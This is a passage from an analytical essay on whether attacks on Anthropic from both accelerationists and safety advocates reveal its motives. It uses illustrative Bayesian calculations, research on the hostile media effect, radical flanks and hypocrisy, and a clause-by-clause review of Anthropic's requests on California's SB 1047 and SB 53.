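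Mistakes in both directions are better evidence against bias than complaints from both sides. Andrew Dilnot and Michael Blastland reviewed the BBC's coverage of taxation and public spending, and found weaknesses that could seem to favour the left in some places and the right in others. According to Nuffield College's *BBC Impartiality Review Published*, they thought this counted against a charge of systematic political bias. They could judge this because they had examined the coverage itself. Someone could review Anthropic's proposals clause by clause in the same way. Honest misjudgments should make some clauses too strict and others too lenient, while self-interest should push most of them in the direction that suits the company.

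People in Washington use Anthropic's position as a rough gauge. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht places the company between safety organizations and the rest of the industry. He says people reason behind closed doors that if Anthropic supports a policy, "it can't be that toxic". Anthropic's support seems a fair guide to whether industry could accept a bill, but not to whether the bill would work.

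### How a rule can be both weak and self-serving

Ranking rules by strictness doesn't show who profits from them. The charge that Anthropic is capturing regulation and the charge that it wants regulation to be too weak can therefore both be true.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count lobbying to weaken rules as a possible route to capture, as Carpenter and Moss do. They conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in early 2024, and did not approach anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI. Most interviewees worried that industry would get rules that were too weak, or no rules. Only three interviews touched on using AI policy to affect competition.

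Two of those three experts doubted that entry barriers mattered much. One said that AI developers were not trying to build them because they had not yet managed to commercialize their products. Anthropic's sales have since made that argument outdated. The other said that the idea of a regulatory barrier "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs." This is still a good point against Sacks about frontier models, since anyone who can pay for such a run can probably pay to comply with regulations.

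A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company might benefit from a modest rule by asking the government to make its existing practices compulsory. The company would avoid new spending on compliance, and its competitors would have to raise their practices to its level.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each developer would need to spend $500 million a year on testing to contain the danger. The leading company already spends $100 million and its rival spends $20 million. A law requiring $100 million would cost the leader nothing extra and the rival another $80 million, and would leave both $400 million short of what is needed. An accelerationist could fairly say that the law favours the leader, and a safety advocate could fairly say that it is far too weak. If the law also overrode a state law requiring $300 million, it would also protect the leader from a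 stricter rule.

But a sincere company might propose the same law. It presumably adopted its tests because it thought them worthwhile, and it would want other companies to run them too.

Some critics make both complaints. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that the leaked draft was weak, read like a victory for Anthropic's business interests, and could prevent stronger regulation later. The two complaints would contradict each other only if both were about the total burden on developers and used the same idea of the public interest, because a burden can't be both heavier and lighter than the public interest requires.

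### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how far an observation should change a belief. For an explanation H and an observation E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the prior, or how probable the explanation seemed beforehand. P(E | H) is how probable the observation would be if the explanation were true. P(E) is the overall probability of the observation, the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the explanations. How far the observation favors one explanation over another depends on how their values of P(E | H) compare. Dividing one value by the other gives a likelihood ratio, and an observation with a ratio close to 1 should hardly change anyone's mind.

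Anthropic may be sincere, it may be positioning itself shrewdly for the sake of its reputation, or it may be seeking self-serving rules at the public's expense. Its critics judge it by different standards, so attacks from both sides would be likely whatever its motive.

Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that three explanations of the company's behavior start out equally likely: it is sincere, it is shrewdly positioned, or it is seeking self-serving rules. Suppose also that the probability of attacks from both sides is 0.9 under each of the first two explanations and 0.8 under the third. Multiplying each by one third gives 0.30, 0.30 and 0.27, which add up to 0.87. Dividing by that total gives updated probabilities of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.31, which add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. Someone who began with no idea of the company's motive would therefore learn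 very little about it from the attacks.

Now suppose the company privately asks lawmakers for something weaker than it supports in public. Assume the probability of this is 0.2 for a sincere company, 0.5 for a shrewdly positioned one and 0.7 for one seeking self-serving rules. Alternatively, suppose the company makes a large sacrifice on principle, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 respectively. The table shows the resulting beliefs in each case.

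| Observations | Sincere | Shrewdly positioned | Seeking self-serving rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Attacks from both sides | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Attacks and a weaker private request | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Attacks and a large cost accepted | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Attacks, a weaker private request and a large cost | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

Either of the later observations is much stronger evidence than the attacks. A self-serving company is 3.5 times as likely as a sincere one to make the weaker private request, but a sincere company is four times as likely to bear the large cost. Together, the two observations barely change the odds between sincerity and self-interest. Shrewd positioning becomes the best-supported explanation because it fits both moderately well.

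### Where the numbers are open to dispute

The 0.2 is probably the easiest number to dispute. A sincere company might ask for less in private because it thinks Congress will pass nothing stronger, or because it hasn't finished working out what it wants. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave the second reason for the leaked draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said the draft did not include everything the company would ultimately like to see in law, partly because some of its ideas were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz replied that circulating a bill shows what a company is asking for. Anyone who finds Cimino persuasive might raise the 0.2 to 0.4. With all three observations, that changes the result to 0.50 for sincere, 0.31 for shrewdly positioned and 0.19 for self-serving, so the leading explanation depends on one debatable guess.

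People seldom leak a document that makes a company look consistent. If Anthropic sends out enough drafts and emails, something embarrassing is likely to surface eventually even if the company's motives are good, which is another reason for a number higher than 0.2. On the other hand, Wei and colleagues observe that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so a high figure for the less admirable motives looks realistic.

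Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that, for a company with a given motive, the private request and the accepted cost are unrelated. That assumption may be wrong, because a company could accept a conspicuous cost to draw attention away from its private requests.

Two people could agree on every likelihood and still disagree about Anthropic because they started with different beliefs. Someone who begins 80 per cent sure that the company is seeking self-serving rules, and splits the remaining probability evenly, will still be 73 per cent sure after all three observations.

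A more basic fault is that the example treats the three explanations as mutually exclusive, while real motives mix. A probability of 0.33 for "sincere" doesn't mean that a third of Anthropic's staff are sincere, or that everyone there is sincere a third of the time. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that some people in industry truly support regulation, but that others with more selfish aims can co-opt their positions.

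A fourth possible explanation is that the company is sincere about the danger but bends particular clauses in its own favour. If all four explanations have a prior of one quarter, and the probabilities of the attacks, the private request and the cost under this one are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, its posterior probability is 0.41, the highest of the four. That is partly because the chosen numbers favour it, but one would also expect mixed motives to produce evidence that points in opposite directions.

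### Predictable critics and surprising ones

Some critics are much more informative than others, though the example so far treats them all alike. The political scientist Randall Calvert, in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), studied how a rational decision-maker should use imperfect advice and found that biased advice can be worth seeking out even when it is no easier to get than neutral advice. This is because an adviser who speaks against a known bias is highly informative, as Kydd (2003) explains in *Which Side Are You On?*. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert leaders to the harm in a proposal in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

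This example adapts a simple model from Montanari and Nunnari's *Audi Alteram Partem* (2024). Suppose that a critic always attacks self-serving bills but also attacks some fair ones, and that an official thinks there is a 0.4 chance that a bill is self-serving. If the critic attacks 90 per cent of fair bills, an attack raises that estimate only to 0.43. If the critic is usually an ally of the company and attacks just 10 per cent of fair bills, an attack raises it to 0.87. Since both critics always attack self-serving bills, a bill that either of them does not attack must be fair.

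Sacks is close to the 90 per cent critic on state AI laws, as is Elmore on anything Anthropic does while it keeps training models. Their attacks may be correct, but they would probably have made them either way. Stein-Perlman rated Anthropic above its rivals, so his complaint that it resists rules beyond transparency deserves more weight than theirs.

Concessions from hostile critics deserve extra weight for the same reason. Shapira's admission that Anthropic's employees are truly worried does nothing to help his case. If Sacks ever said that a state law Anthropic supported was harmless to startups, that would be stronger evidence than many more posts accusing the company of fear-mongering.

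Some evidence suggests that voters reason like this. *Media Bias and Influence* (Knight and Chiang, 2008) found that newspaper endorsements make readers more likely to support the recommended candidate, and that the effect depends on how surprising the endorsement is. The researchers estimated only a 10 per cent chance that The New York Times would endorse George W. Bush in 2000, so the newspaper's endorsement of Al Gore had minimal impact, according to Nieman Lab (2008). The Denver Post's endorsement of Gore was among the most convincing, because the researchers would have expected that paper to choose Bush.

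An attack may even improve someone's opinion of its target. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes conditions in which a rational voter who already likes a candidate likes the candidate more after hearing something negative. A safety advocate who distrusts Sacks might similarly reason that Anthropic must be doing something useful if it makes him so angry. A shrewdly positioned company might therefore not mind his attacks much, which is one reason to put the probability of a two-sided attack as high as 0.9 under that explanation.

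### When critics and companies choose their words

In Calvert's model, advisers do not choose their words to get what they want, but Anthropic's critics can. A safety advocate friendly to Anthropic might denounce a tolerable bill to pull the company toward a better bill, and the criticism would then be less surprising than it looked.

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, rebuilt Calvert's model with advisers who pursue their own ends. A project is worth a known amount to the policymaker, plus or minus an unknown amount that only the adviser can see. Suppose the known part is 4 and the unknown part is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10. An adviser who values the known part at −5 will object whenever the unknown part is below 5. When this adviser objects, the unknown part averages −2.5, so the policymaker still expects a gain of 1.5 and should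 go ahead. An adviser who values the known part at 4, as the policymaker does, objects only when the unknown part is below −4. It then averages −7, so the policymaker should expect a loss of 3 and stop. Calvert's lesson about hostile advisers therefore still holds, so officials who want to pass a bill can rationally ignore objections from people who dislike nearly all bills.

Anthropic acts as an adviser when it warns governments about AI, and Kydd's work suggests why its warnings don't persuade Sacks. In 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's leader that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The message was true, but the Argentines didn't believe it. Haig sympathized with the British and would have had reason to say the same thing if it were false. In Kydd's model, even a neutral mediator who only wants to prevent war has this problem, because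 exaggerating the other side's resolve makes peace more likely. Only a mediator who leans toward the listener's side can credibly urge restraint. On this reasoning, a fellow accelerationist who became alarmed about AI would have a much better chance of persuading Sacks than Anthropic does.

The two camps disagree partly about whether Anthropic's warnings serve its interests or hurt them. A warning from an AI company is surprising and deserves attention if frightening people about AI mostly drives away customers, but it is predictable if fear brings rules that help the company. Leicht thinks that AI developers have some incentive not to raise false alarms, but that people will discount evidence from a company that also campaigns for particular laws. He adds that this gives Anthropic a reason to publish even more alarming findings to compensate, which could only deepen the suspicion.

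### Would a company seeking favours anger the government?

The two-sided attack may be stronger evidence than the example suggests. A company that wants favours from a government would normally try to stay on good terms with it, but Anthropic quarrelled publicly with the White House. Someone might therefore put the probability that a self-serving company would draw attacks from both sides at only 0.3, not 0.8. The attacks alone would then leave the self-serving explanation with a probability of 0.14 and the other two with 0.43 each. That is a real shift, but it doesn't help distinguish sincerity from shrewd positioning.

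Leicht offers some evidence for this argument. He notes that other technology companies moved closer to the Trump administration while Anthropic kept its distance. He thinks this put the company's own business at risk, because the administration controls profitable export opportunities and many kinds of federal support for building AI infrastructure. Anthropic was also not on the guest list for a high-level White House event on AI. Leicht thinks the easiest explanation for the company's behavior is that it was acting on principle.

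But a company might seek favourable rules, misjudge the reaction and make an enemy by accident. Amodei's statement of October 2025, with its long list of agreements with the administration, suggests that Anthropic did not want the quarrel. Hostility that a company tried to avoid is weaker evidence of its principles than hostility it knowingly accepted. Favourable rules could also come from the states. Sacks complained about state laws, and a company could hope for help from California while the administration was angry with it.

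It could also be waiting for a different president. Leicht himself raises the possibility that if the public turns against AI and the technology companies closest to Trump, a company that kept its distance might be better placed in 2028. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues similarly described large companies supporting regulation for political advantage while their competitors do something unpopular.

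Leicht doubts that such a plan would suit Anthropic, because the company says it expects AI to transform the world within very few years. If it believes that, it has little reason to antagonize the present government for the sake of one that would take office in 2029. This objection holds only if Anthropic believes its own forecasts, and Sacks, who accuses it of fear-mongering, is unlikely to accept that it does.

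## Experiments on how opposed groups judge the same source

The worked example assumed that both sides were likely to attack Anthropic whatever its motive. Psychologists have tested a similar assumption for forty years, usually by showing opposed groups the same news report. Their results mostly support it, but opposed groups make opposite complaints less reliably than the most famous experiment suggests.

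### The Beirut study

In September 1982, after Israeli troops had moved into West Beirut, a Lebanese militia massacred civilians in two refugee camps. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same six segments of American network news, 36 minutes in total, about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. Sixty-eight students described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. They rated the coverage from 1 (biased against Israel) to 9 (biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. The pro-Israeli students gave it an average of 2.9 and the pro-Arab students 6.7. This tendency of partisans to see the same coverage as slanted against their own side is called the hostile media effect.

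The researchers considered two explanations. The groups may have applied different standards. Someone who thinks the truth is almost entirely on one side will find a balanced report unfair, even while agreeing with an opponent about what was in it. The groups may also have perceived the report's content differently. Pro-Arab students thought 42 per cent of the references to Israel were favourable and 26 per cent unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students put the figures at 16 and 57 per cent. The gap in the fairness ratings remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, so both explanations seem to be partly right.

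The "different baselines" explanation holds that Anthropic's critics judge it by different standards. Here, different standards led students with nothing to gain from complaining to make opposite complaints. The second explanation should matter less for professional critics, because the students watched a tape once and answered from memory, while a lobbyist can reread a bill and quote the clause.

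In both partisan groups, students who rated their own knowledge of the conflict more highly saw more bias against their side (correlations of about 0.3 and 0.4). Vallone and colleagues suggested that these students knew more facts that a fairer report could have included. But they also cared more about the conflict, and the study could not fully separate the effect of knowing more from the effect of caring more. Sacks and Samin both know and care a great deal about AI policy, so one might expect them to see more slant in Anthropic's proposals than a casual reader would. They might also see more because they have spotted real faults.

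The students also drew conclusions about motive. The pro-Arab group thought the editors personally favoured Israel, and the pro-Israeli group thought they leaned somewhat against it, though the study gave them no evidence beyond the broadcasts. Sacks similarly infers a "strategy" from state laws he dislikes. He may be right about Anthropic, but people seem to infer motives readily from very little evidence.

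### How large the effect is

The Beirut result is much larger than most that followed. *The Hostile Media Effect* (Krismer, 2020), a preregistered master's thesis at the University of Vienna, combined 46 results from 23 experiments. On average, the opposed camps' ratings differed by 0.67 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.93. The difference in the Beirut study was 2.24, the largest of the 46.

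If the ratings follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each camp, a difference of 2.24 means that their ratings will differ in the expected direction about 94 per cent of the time. For a difference of 0.67, the figure is about 68 per cent, and with no effect it would be 50 per cent.

An earlier meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim (2011) covered 34 studies and found a correlation of 0.296, which converts to a difference of roughly 0.62. Krismer criticized its statistical methods and its inclusion of surveys that asked about news coverage in general, where nobody knew what the respondents had watched. The two averages are still close, but 12 studies appear in both meta-analyses.

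The meta-analyses disagree about whether the effect is stronger among people who are deeply involved in an issue, which is the most important question for understanding professional critics. Hansen and Kim found that it was, though the result was barely statistically significant. Krismer found no reliable difference, but had to measure involvement crudely, by whether each study had kept only participants with strong opinions.

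The effect is also smaller in more recent studies. The Beirut experiment is probably part of the reason, since it is sixteen years older than any other study in the sample, but studies from 2001 and 2002 also found larger effects than most later ones. About 80 per cent of the variation in the results came from differences between studies, so the topic and the people studied matter a lot.

Before their study of Beirut coverage, Vallone and colleagues ran pilot studies using articles about Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan. The 1980 presidential election was over, most participants no longer cared, and the pilots found no general tendency to see hostile bias. In a telephone survey of 160 voters three days before the election, 66 per cent had said the media were generally fair, but 89 per cent of those who saw favouritism thought it went against their own candidate.

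The survey also suggests caution in interpreting criticism of Anthropic, since people who think its policy positions are reasonable seldom publish a dossier about them, just as people who think coverage is fair seldom write to the editor. A company could therefore face loud attacks from both camps while many people in each camp thought it was doing fairly well. Public complaints may also be tactical, as Vallone and colleagues point out that partisans sometimes protest in the hope of better treatment. A protest therefore doesn't prove that the protester perceives a bias.

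### Opposite complaints about a slanted source

These experiments do not show that a source criticized by both sides is fair. The neutral students in the Beirut study gave the coverage an average of 3.8, so they thought it leaned against Israel. Vallone and colleagues did not conclude that this made the pro-Israeli students right. Americans who called themselves neutral might have favoured Israel without realizing it, and the better-informed neutrals rated the coverage about midway between the two partisan groups' ratings. The researchers left it to anyone willing to analyse the broadcasts to determine whether the coverage was fair.

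Opposed groups don't always complain in opposite directions, either. In 22 of the 46 results that Krismer collected, both camps' averages fell on the same side of the midpoint, so they agreed about which way the report leaned and disagreed only about how far. An attack from both sides therefore suggests that neither camp sees the source as firmly on its own side, which is about as much as the line model allowed. When hostile camps agree, as Sacks and Stein-Perlman do that Anthropic accepts more regulation than its competitors, different standards can't easily explain the agreement.

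### The same text as a news story and as a student's essay

Whether a balanced text annoys partisans depends on where they find it. In *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, Gunther and Schmitt (2004) gave opposed groups identical information about genetically modified food, presented as either a news story or a student's essay. One group was made up of researchers who favoured biotechnology and the other of members of a food cooperative that opposed modified food, according to *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?* from UW-Madison's College of Agricultural and Life Sciences. These participants were more like Anthropic's professional critics than the Stanford students were, because some of them worked in the field.

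Both groups thought the news story was biased against them. When they believed the text was a student's essay, the effect disappeared, and on some measures each side thought it favoured its own view. Krismer puts the difference between the camps at 0.81 standard deviations for the news story and 0.12 for the essay. Gunther and Schmitt think reach may explain this, because people worry about how a newspaper article will affect its other readers, whereas hardly anyone reads a student's essay.

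A 2006 follow-up by Gunther and Liebhart found much the same. By Krismer's calculations, the difference was 0.50 and 0.55 in the two versions with a wide audience, and close to zero or slightly reversed in the two with a small audience. But a 2012 dissertation by Brubaker, which Krismer also includes, found differences of 0.50 to 0.55 regardless of audience size. Across all the experiments, the contrast between wide and small audiences was not statistically significant, and only five of the results involved small audiences.

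If reach matters, Anthropic should expect harsh readings of anything that could become law, because laws bind people who never chose to deal with the company. LeCun's reply to Murphy partly fits this pattern, since the cyberattack report had begun to seem like something that might influence legislation. But he held his view before the report came out, so reach could explain only the timing of his complaint.

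Evidence is mixed on whether a source's name matters. Arpan and Raney (2003), in *An experimental investigation of news source and the hostile media effect*, gave 203 people a balanced story about their home-town college football team. The story appeared in the home-town paper, a paper from a rival university's town or one from a neutral town, and how much hostility people perceived depended on the paper. Kaufhold (2024), by contrast, showed 1,332 Americans material from Fox News and MSNBC and found that partisans thought the other side's content was hostile, but not the outlets themselves. Measuring how much of the anger at Anthropic's proposals is due to its name would require showing critics the same bill with and without the name.

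Perryman, Foley and Wagner (2020), in *Is Bad News Biased?*, showed 863 people stories about election polls. Partisans tended to think the stories were biased against their candidate, and more so when that candidate was behind. Sacks was also on the losing side when he attacked Anthropic, because the Senate had refused to block state AI laws. But Anthropic had helped to cause that loss by opposing the block, whereas a poll story only reports a loss.

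Another possible objection is that these experiments make people read things they would never choose. Using data from 11 countries, Goldman and Mutz argue that outside the laboratory people mostly see their own news sources as friendly, which is a good reason not to assume that everyone feels surrounded by hostile media. This is less reassuring for Anthropic, because people can't opt out of a federal law the way they can stop reading a newspaper they dislike.

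The biggest difference between these studies and the dispute over Anthropic is that a news programme is supposed to be neutral, whereas Anthropic is an advocate with money at stake and doesn't claim to be a referee. Vallone and colleagues thought their analysis might extend to referees, family counsellors and labour arbitrators, who are all meant to be impartial too. The experiments make it plausible that Anthropic would have critics on both sides even if its proposals were fair, but they give no reason to think the proposals are fair.

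### Whether radical critics help a moderate company

An attack from safety advocates might help Anthropic by making it look moderate. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank and have long disagreed about whether it helps or harms the moderates. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this in two online experiments with American participants, one about animal rights (1,116 people) and a preregistered one about climate change (1,656 people).

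Participants first read about one activist group, whose agenda and tactics the researchers varied separately. In the animal rights experiment, the moderate agenda was better conditions on farms and less meat-eating, and the radical one was a complete end to using animals for food. Moderate tactics were peaceful marches and teach-ins, while radical tactics included blocking traffic and pouring blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and said how much they supported it.

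Support for the second, moderate group was slightly higher when the first group had used radical tactics. In the animal rights experiment, it averaged 5.25 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.01 when the first group's tactics were moderate. In the climate experiment, it averaged 73.2 out of 100, compared with 69.3. Both differences are about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants saw the second group as less radical by comparison and identified with it more. The first group lost much more support by using radical tactics than the second group gained, since its support in the animal rights experiment fell by almost a whole point on the same 7-point scale.

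A radical agenda did not raise support for the moderate group in either experiment. This counts against the view that Elmore's call for a pause makes Anthropic look reasonable. Elmore, Shapira and Samin have radical aims, but the attacks discussed here are dossiers, essays and interviews. These results suggest that demanding a halt in an interview would do little for Anthropic's public standing, while smashing a data centre's windows might improve it slightly.

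Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments probably made participants more likely to contrast the groups, because they read about one immediately after the other. The researchers also warn that opponents can reduce or even reverse the benefit by persuading the public that radicals and moderates are the same group. Sriram Krishnan's phrase "AI safety industrial complex" does something like this, since it groups Anthropic with people who want it to shut down.

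The results are also hard to apply to Anthropic because the experiments did not test what happens when the radicals' main target is the moderate group itself, as it is when safety advocates attack Anthropic. The participants were also members of the public, not congressional staff who have read a bill. An official might well think better of a company for resisting demands to stop all AI development, but might equally learn from the same critics which clause is weak. If Anthropic does benefit from the contrast, that wouldn't show that it wanted or invited the attacks, since a sincere company would benefit just as much.

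### Why a company that claims to be safe might attract more anger

Shapira calls Anthropic arguably the worst offender, even though other safety advocates rate it above its rivals. One possible reason is that people resent hypocrisy more than open wrongdoing. *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) proposes that condemning bad behaviour signals that one behaves well, and that people dislike hypocrites because the signal is false.

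The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes five studies that tested this. In the first, 619 participants read about characters in situations such as a student cheating on a take-home exam or an athlete using banned drugs. They thought better of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only if they had no information about what that character did. In the second, condemning the behaviour improved a character's reputation more than claiming not to do it. In the third, participants thought worse of someone who illegally downloaded music while condemning the practice than of someone who did it and lied about it.

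In the fourth study, which matters most for Anthropic, some characters condemned a behaviour but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants judged these "honest hypocrites" no more harshly than people who did the same thing and never criticized anyone. The fifth study showed that the admission has to concern the same behaviour, since admitting to a different but equally serious fault did not help.

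This theory fits Samin's dossier fairly well. Much of what he alleges is concealment, such as severance agreements that former employees could not reveal and private lobbying that contradicted public statements. If Anthropic has presented itself as unusually careful and then acted otherwise in private, it has sent a false signal that a rival that never claimed to be so careful has not. The fifth study suggests that Anthropic's openness about other things, including that it builds technology it considers dangerous, would not make up for the false signal.

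The theory fits Shapira much less well. Anthropic says publicly that AI could be catastrophic and that it is building it anyway, so on this point it is at worst an honest hypocrite, and the theory predicts that critics should treat it no worse than a company that keeps quiet. Shapira does treat it worse, but he accuses it of recklessness, a charge that doesn't depend on the company being insincere.

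People may also be less forgiving of honesty about an awkward position than the fourth study implies. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports that, across six studies with 3,545 participants, people who openly said lying is sometimes acceptable, and behaved accordingly, could face greater social penalties than hypocrites who preached strict honesty. Anthropic's middle position, that AI is dangerous and the company is building it carefully, is similarly qualified. If people dislike such positions, a company concerned only with its reputation might have done better to choose a simpler one. This is slight evidence against the idea that Anthropic's position is just shrewd marketing, though a company selling to businesses may care little about what makes individuals likeable.

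Dong and colleagues (2021) found that perceived competence also helps determine when hypocrisy provokes moral outrage, even when the competence has nothing to do with the hypocritical act. They call this the "Calculating Hypocrites Effect". It may be relevant here because Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated" regulatory capture strategy.

*The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* argues that people usually accuse someone of hypocrisy when that person's message threatens them, because the accusation helps them dismiss it. This would explain accelerationists better than safety advocates, who already believe Anthropic's warnings. Some advocates do want to reject the company's argument that careful developers should be at the frontier, and calling it hypocritical is one way to avoid answering that argument. But people with a motive to look for inconsistencies can still find real ones.

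In all of Jordan and colleagues' hypocrisy scenarios, the researchers specified what the character had done, and participants took it as given. Much of the argument about Anthropic is over what it has done. A company also has many people speaking for it. If a lobbyist asks for a weaker law than a co-founder recommends on a podcast, one of them may be deceiving the public, or they may disagree.

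## What Anthropic asked for in public debates over AI laws

Private lobbying is hard to check, but Anthropic has also made many of its requests in signed letters, testimony and published proposals. These documents date from 2023 to the summer of 2026 and are detailed enough to show who would have borne the burden of each provision the company wanted.

### Mandatory tests in 2023

In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that new AI models should have to pass rigorous safety tests during development and before release (Amodei, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*). He compared the models to cars and aeroplanes, and suggested that Congress could make the tests compulsory for all models. He said that because AI systems were so hard to control, standards this strict might substantially slow the whole field, which "may be a necessary outcome".

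Amodei proposed no exemption for small companies. Testing has large fixed costs, which would have burdened startups training their own models the most. Sacks's charge fits this testimony better than it fits anything Anthropic backed later. LeCun could also have cited the testimony, because Amodei warned that bad actors might repurpose powerful open-source models and listed "uncontrolled release" alongside theft as a way they could get trained models. But he did not ask for a ban on open models, and "uncontrolled release" could just mean a leak.

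But Amodei had only outlined these rules, so no company had to budget for them yet. California's SB 1047 is a better test because the state legislature was about to vote on it.

### What Anthropic wanted changed in SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, including tests good enough to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. The state could have sued a developer whose protocol fell short, even if nobody had been hurt. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance.

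In its "support if amended" letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written. It wanted the law to deter bad practice by holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Every large developer would have to publish a protocol but could decide what went into it. A developer would be more likely to be liable for a catastrophe if a poor protocol had contributed to it.

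The letter doesn't support Samin's dossier, which says Anthropic opposed any enforcement before harm, compulsory protocols and whistleblower protection. Anthropic accepted penalties before harm for a company that failed to publish or implement its protocol, lied about it or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. It wanted to narrow the whistleblower protections, not remove them. But it did want to remove an important power, the state's ability to decide that an honest, published protocol wasn't good enough.

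Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reported that lawmakers had accepted proposals from Anthropic and others. Samin counts nine requests by Anthropic and says five were met in full, three were met in part, and one, on the deadline for reporting safety incidents, was refused. Anthropic called the result "halfway" between the original bill and the version it wanted.

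A list of the amendments by Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, makes it possible to check both counts. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. Anthropic's six main requests fared as follows:

- Fewer penalties before harm: largely met. The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, but the attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction earlier.
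- No Frontier Model Division: met in form. An existing state agency took over its most important duties and gained the power to write binding rules for auditors.
- Making the quality of a company's protocol count when a court asks whether it took reasonable care: met.
- No requirement for uniform prices for computing power and AI models: met.
- No identity checks on customers who buy large amounts of computing power: refused.
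- Narrower whistleblower protections: met in part at most. Wiener eased the duties on contractors, but Anthropic said he had not addressed its main concern.

Samin's count of one refusal is therefore too low. Anthropic's "halfway" also understates how much it won on enforcement, which it had called one of its central concerns.

Dropping the early penalties would have reduced costs and legal risk for every large developer, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The change gave Anthropic no advantage over them, so the request can't have been an attempt to build an entry barrier. It fits the safety advocates' charge of corrosion much better, because they can show that Anthropic asked to remove a provision that would have bound it. They would still have to show that the change left the public worse off and that Anthropic knew it. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, so the weakened version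 never became law.

Anthropic's objection to the customer checks is harder to explain on safety grounds. Cloud companies would have had to carry out the checks, and one of the largest, Amazon, is a major investor in Anthropic. Samin thinks Anthropic was protecting Amazon's interests. Anthropic said the checks duplicated federal requirements and were unrelated to how developers behave. That may be true, but knowing who is renting enough computing power to train a dangerous model seems useful to anyone worried about catastrophe.

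Anthropic also made a request that helped small companies, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to burden startups with paperwork. It proposed that someone who adapts another company's model should count as a developer only after spending $10 million, or a tenth of the model's original cost if that was more. Wiener adopted a permanent $10 million threshold.

### Anthropic's reasons and the replies to them

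Anthropic mainly argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Its own Responsible Scaling Policy was less than a year old, and the company had found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It warned that a state agency with no experience building AI models might lock the whole industry into poor practices.

Amodei had said something similar in 2023, when he told the Senate that the science of testing was in its infancy. But at that time he concluded that the government should both fund better testing and require models to pass tests.

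Samin replies that the law often punishes recklessness before anyone is hurt, as it does with reckless driving. He also points to Britain's AI Security Institute as proof that a government can hire people who have built frontier models.

Liability after the fact is also weak because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a developer worth $50 billion causes a catastrophe that costs $500 billion, other people will bear at least nine-tenths of the damage whatever the court decides, so the threat of a lawsuit gives the developer too little reason to prevent it. The worst catastrophes Anthropic warns about might also leave no working courts to hear a lawsuit.

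Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It thought companies like itself could manage the burden of complying, and noted that the bill largely exempted smaller ones. It still worried about the rules for auditors and about injunctions. It also said more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established.

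Samin complains that Anthropic's August letter was not formal support. The July letter had "SUPPORT IF AMENDED" in its subject line, while the August one gave only the bill's number and author, and he says officials in Sacramento would not have filed it as a letter of support. Anthropic broke no written promise, because in July it had promised support only if Wiener made every change it asked for. But Anthropic could have asked Newsom to sign a bill it thought would probably help prevent mass deaths, and it did not.

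### SB 53 and the claim about startups

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, required much less. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes it as a "very light-touch approach" based on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and then follow it, but the law doesn't set a standard for the framework's contents. This is close to what Anthropic had proposed in July 2024.

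The law's full duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Amodei described companies below that revenue as exempt, which is nearly right, but those that have trained such a model must still report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish a short notice with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Nextgov mistakenly described the revenue threshold as a profit threshold, which would have exempted large developers that were losing money from the full duties.

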